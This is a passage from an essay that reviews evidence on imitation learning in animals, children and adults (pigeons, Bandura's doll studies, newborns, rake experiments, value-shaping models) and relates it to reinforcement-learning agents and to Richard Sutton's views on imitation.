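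The best evidence that animals copy what worked, as Kokotajlo's Level 3 requires, comes from a pigeon experiment that Heyes describes. The observers watched other pigeons peck to get food lit in one colour and step to get food lit in another. The researchers then repeatedly showed the observers one colour without food and the other with free food, which made the first colour less attractive. When the observers could act for themselves, they less often performed the action that had brought food in that colour. They had evidently remembered what each action achieved for another bird, and took into account whether they still wanted it.

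### Where association may fall short

*Social learning through associative processes* (2019), a theoretical paper, explains that a pigeon can learn to peck when it sees others pecking, because pecking then tends to bring food. But the pigeon would have to learn each such response separately, so learning this way cannot produce a general ability to imitate. And because the sight of other birds triggers the response, the pigeon will not peck for this reason when it is alone. Borsa and colleagues' simulated agent, which waited for its teacher to come back, had the same problem.

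Heyes's account is less vulnerable, since links between the sight of a movement and the movement itself can work for any action for which the observer has them. Critics object that if all imitation used the same general process, someone who is good at one kind should be good at the rest. *What's Special about Human Imitation?* compares humans with enculturated apes, which grew up among people, and reports that success at imitation in one domain did not lead to success in others. However, an ape that has often seen and made a certain hand movement may have had no such experience with another kind of action. Uneven ability is therefore compatible with Heyes's account, though it suggests that a general process doesn't by itself produce a general skill.

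### Learning without acting

Miller and Dollard's learners had to copy and be rewarded for it. In 1965, Albert Bandura showed that children could learn an action before they had copied it or been rewarded for it. He showed 66 nursery-school children a short film in which an adult attacked an inflatable doll in several unusual ways. A third of the children saw the adult rewarded, a third saw the adult punished, and the rest saw neither. Each child then spent ten minutes in a room with a similar doll. Those who had seen the punishment copied less.

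Bandura then offered all the children juice and stickers for every action they could reproduce, and the differences between the groups disappeared. The children who had seen the punishment had therefore learned as much as the others, but had chosen not to imitate the actions.

The children also imitated without seeing anyone succeed. *On the origin of the reward function*, a paper on how people acquire their motives, describes an experiment by Bandura and colleagues in which the adult was neither rewarded nor punished. Children who had watched the adult were nevertheless more aggressive towards the doll than children who had watched nobody.

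A plain model-free agent would learn nothing from the film, since it would take no action and receive no reward. But the children in Bandura's experiment may have acquired the ability to learn from films through earlier rewards. They were about three and a half to six years old, and copying had presumably been rewarded many times. The agents in GoalCycle3D also remembered a demonstration while their weights stayed fixed, after training in which remembering had brought reward. In RL terms, Bandura observed learning within an episode but could not observe how the children had acquired that ability.

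Watching others can even change what a child finds rewarding, which does not happen in the simulated agents. *Cultural Incentive Learning*, a 2025 review, describes an experiment in which children aged three to five received a plastic disc for each correct response. The discs did not improve their performance until they had watched other children receive the same discs, without being able to see what those children had done to get them. An ordinary RL agent can change how it pursues reward by watching others, but the developer decides what the reward is.

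### Newborns

A newborn has had almost no time to learn from reward, so imitation at birth would be strong evidence for an inherited mechanism. Facial gestures are a particularly good test because an infant cannot see its own face, and so cannot watch itself to form the links that Heyes describes.

Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore (1977) reported that infants aged 12 to 21 days copied adults who stuck out their tongues or opened their mouths. Their two experiments included only 18 infants. Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues (2016) showed 106 infants eleven different things, including facial expressions, hand gestures and moving objects, at one, three, six and nine weeks of age. The infants were no more likely to stick out their tongues after seeing someone do it than after seeing something else, and there was no consistent evidence that they imitated the other gestures.

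Meltzoff and colleagues replied in 2018 that the larger study had serious methodological flaws. They reanalysed its data and found that the infants did copy tongue protrusion. Jacqueline Davis and colleagues (2021) later combined 336 results from many studies and found a positive effect on average, but its size varied between research groups. The groups may differ in some unidentified aspect of method, or some may have had more freedom in how they analysed their results.

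The evidence for imitation in newborns is too uncertain to settle the question. Even if newborns do copy tongue protrusion, copying only that gesture would be far from a general ability to imitate.

### Copying results and copying methods

Michael Tomasello, a psychologist who has compared apes with children for decades, argues that apes mainly learn from others what can be done with an object, which he calls emulation. In his view, children also copy how the other person did it, because they see the action as intentional.

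In an experiment by Katherine Nagell, Raquel Olguin and Tomasello (1993), chimpanzees and two-year-old children watched someone pull in an object with a rake. In one condition, the demonstrator used the rake with its teeth down, so that the object could slip between them. In another, the demonstrator first turned the rake over, which worked better. The children tended to use the method they had seen, even when it was the worse one. The chimpanzees learned that the rake was useful, but they used it in much the same way whichever method they had watched.

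By this standard, most of the simulated agents did something closer to emulation. They learned where to go, or in what order to visit places, and could use any movements that got them there. Kokotajlo's Level 3 requires no more than this, since it concerns doing what worked for others. Faithful copying becomes more valuable when an observer cannot tell which steps matter, as with a long recipe whose purpose is unclear.

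Other evidence weakens the contrast between humans and animals. Heyes describes a frame-by-frame analysis of marmosets that had watched another marmoset remove the lid from a film canister. Their head and mouth movements matched the demonstrator's more closely than those of marmosets that had learned to remove the lid on their own. She accepts that humans may be able to imitate longer sequences and more kinds of action, but sees this as a difference of degree.

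### Computational models of observers

Psychologists can also test which learning rule best predicts people's choices when they see others choose. In *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation* (Najar, Bonnet and colleagues, 2020), participants repeatedly chose between two symbols, one of which won points more often. Between their own choices, they saw another player's choices but never the results. The other player was in fact a program that picked the better symbol either 80% or 20% of the time.

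The researchers compared three ways in which the other player's choice might influence the participant:

1. It makes the participant more likely to choose the same symbol next time, with no effect on what the participant thinks the symbol is worth.
2. The participant works out what the other player prefers, and takes this into account.
3. It raises the value that the participant places on the symbol, much as winning a point would.

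In the third model, called value shaping, the value Q of the symbol that the other player chose changes as follows:

Q ← Q + α(1 − Q)

Here α is the rate of imitation. If Q is 0.5 and α is 0.2, seeing the choice once raises Q to 0.6, and seeing it again raises Q to 0.68. The effect builds up and continues to influence later choices.

In experiments with 24 and 44 people, value shaping best explained the behaviour of participants who watched the skilled player. It also best fitted data from another 302 people who had watched recordings of real players. When the player was unskilled, participants' behaviour mostly fitted a model in which they ignored the player's choices. Since they never saw the player's results, they may have judged its skill by how often its choices matched their own. They also gave more weight to their own rewards than to the player's choices, even when the player was doing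 better than they were.

An RL agent with this update rule would in effect receive a small reward for agreeing with others, so it would fail the test that copying must be learned without an objective that requires it. If people are born with such a rule, their imitation is weak evidence about what an agent could learn from ordinary reward.

*Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* (Schultner, Molleman and Lindström, 2025) found evidence that people learn from reward how much to follow others. It tested the model described earlier, in which an option's popularity is a feature that people can learn to associate with reward. In the first experiment, 285 people chose 50 times between two colours, one of which paid off 80% of the time and the other 20%. They also saw what 100 earlier players had supposedly chosen. The majority favoured the better colour for half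 the participants and the worse colour for the rest.

The participants then faced two new colours. On the first choice, 92% of those who had seen a reliable majority followed the majority again, compared with 30% of those who had seen an unreliable one. Most people in the second group had learned to do the opposite of what others did, as Miller and Dollard's second group of rats had.

In another experiment, 309 people learned less about a colour when other people's choices predicted the reward equally well. This competition between cues is typical of associative learning, and suggests that people learn from colours and from others' choices by the same process. Across six experiments with 1,941 people in all, this model fitted the data better than value shaping.

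These results support Heyes, but the participants were adults who had been learning from others all their lives. The screen also showed them exactly how many people had chosen each option. Schultner and colleagues accept that people may be born with a bias towards some social information, and that reward then adjusts that bias.

### When the learner's design matters

Keßler and colleagues put both kinds of influence into simulated learners. Besides the learners that moved towards an expert, they simulated a second kind, which added a bonus to the value of any action it saw the expert take, as in value shaping. The researchers combined each with a model-free learner and with one that also learned a model of its surroundings. Once the expert had left, they behaved as follows:

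| Built-in cue | Model-free learner | Learner with a model |
|---|---|---|
| Move towards the expert | Did worse than a model-free learner that had always been alone | Kept improving and ended up best |
| Value the expert's actions more | Stayed about as good as the expert | Stayed about as good as the expert |

Learners that only followed the expert needed a model, but having one made little difference to those that valued the expert's actions. When the researchers swapped two of the rewards after the expert left, the bonuses became misleading and these learners did worse at first, but all the learners with a model recovered.

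The same experience with an expert can thus leave one learner helpless and another better than before. This makes it difficult to compare species, because an animal that gains little from watching others may be able to copy them but lack the means to use what it saw. The simulation also skips the hardest step, since the second kind of learner could read the expert's position and action directly and store them as if they were its own, which no animal can do.

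### Sutton's argument

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of RL, thinks imitation is a poor place to look for the basis of intelligence. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview by Dwarkesh Patel (2025), he argues that animals have basic learning processes for prediction and trial and error, but none for imitation. Infants wave their hands and move their eyes without anyone showing them how. A child may want to make a sound it has heard, but the sound doesn't show the child which muscle movements produce it. Sutton concludes that supervised learning does not happen in nature.

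Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's example of Arctic seal hunters. Finding, killing and safely preparing a seal takes so many steps that nobody could work them all out alone, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agreed, but called such copying "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning". He thought understanding a squirrel would take us most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

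One objection in the LessWrong discussion *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* is that Sutton's denial of imitation makes sense only within his own theory of learning. This objection is roughly right. Sutton has a strong case against imitation learning as an account of how animals learn, because a demonstration does not show the observer which muscle commands to use. But learning to imitate does not require the demonstration to supply those commands. Heyes agrees with Sutton that there is no separate learning process for imitation, yet she describes imitation in pigeons, marmosets and people.

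In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel replies partly by denying that the two kinds of training are fundamentally different. He describes predicting the next token as RL with episodes one token long. We can check this by supposing that a model guesses a token and gets a reward of 1 if it matches the writer's token x, and 0 otherwise. The average policy gradient is then

π(x) ∇ log π(x)

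Imitation learning uses ∇ log π(x), which points in the same direction as the gradient from reward. But if the model gives the right token a probability of 1%, the gradient from reward is 100 times smaller. Imitation learning supplies the right answer even when the model would almost never have guessed it. Sutton's distinction therefore still holds, although the two methods are closely related.

Patel's better reply accepts that learning from reward comes first. He compares evolution to meta-reinforcement learning that produced an RL agent, and adds that this agent can choose to imitate. On this view, imitation may be less basic than trial and error but still necessary for anything that depends on accumulated knowledge. Whether it is "small" depends on whether we want to explain how squirrels learn or how people developed technology such as semiconductors.

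Sutton's argument fits the order of Levels 2 and 3 quite well, since he treats copying as an addition to learning from reward. Heyes's account raises more doubt about whether Level 3 is a separate kind of algorithm. If she is right, a creature can reach it with the learning process it already has, once it notices the right things about others. The evidence is weaker on whether copying belongs below planning, where Kokotajlo puts it, or at the top with culture, as in Dennett's scheme. The finding that tortoises can copy a detour suggests a low position, but the experiments didn't test whether the tortoises could plan.

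### What evolution may supply

Heyes accepts that evolution can play a part. She distinguishes the mechanisms that store information from those that select it, such as perception, attention and motivation, and argues that evolution or experience can tune the selecting mechanisms to other animals. Pinyon jays, which are very social, learned to uncover food better after watching another bird than on their own. Clark's nutcrackers, which are less social but live in a similar way, did equally well either way. The jays may simply watch other birds more closely.

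Experience can have a similar effect. Zenaida doves from a colony that fed together peacefully learned more readily from other doves. Doves from a colony that fought over food learned more readily from grackles, a different species that they fed alongside. The colonies were not genetically distinct, so the difference probably came from the birds' experience. Reader (2016) cautions in *Animal social learning* that researchers could mistake such effects of experience for evolved differences in social learning.

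A simulated agent usually starts without any of this. Its network has random weights and no built-in tendency to attend to other agents, which is why the attention loss made such a difference in GoalCycle3D. Evolution may also have made company rewarding in itself for animals, much like the bonus that some developers give agents for staying near others. And an animal observes others with bodies like its own, which it has practised moving since birth.

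The tortoises come closest to a fair comparison with an agent, because a solitary species is unlikely to have evolved much attention to others. But they could already see, walk and recognise food before the experiment, and Heyes notes that we know little about their earlier contact with other tortoises. An agent that starts with random weights has to learn all of this, as well as how to copy, from the same rewards. The tortoises' success is therefore weak evidence that an agent could learn to copy from reward alone, and an agent's failure to do so would be equally weak evidence against Heyes.
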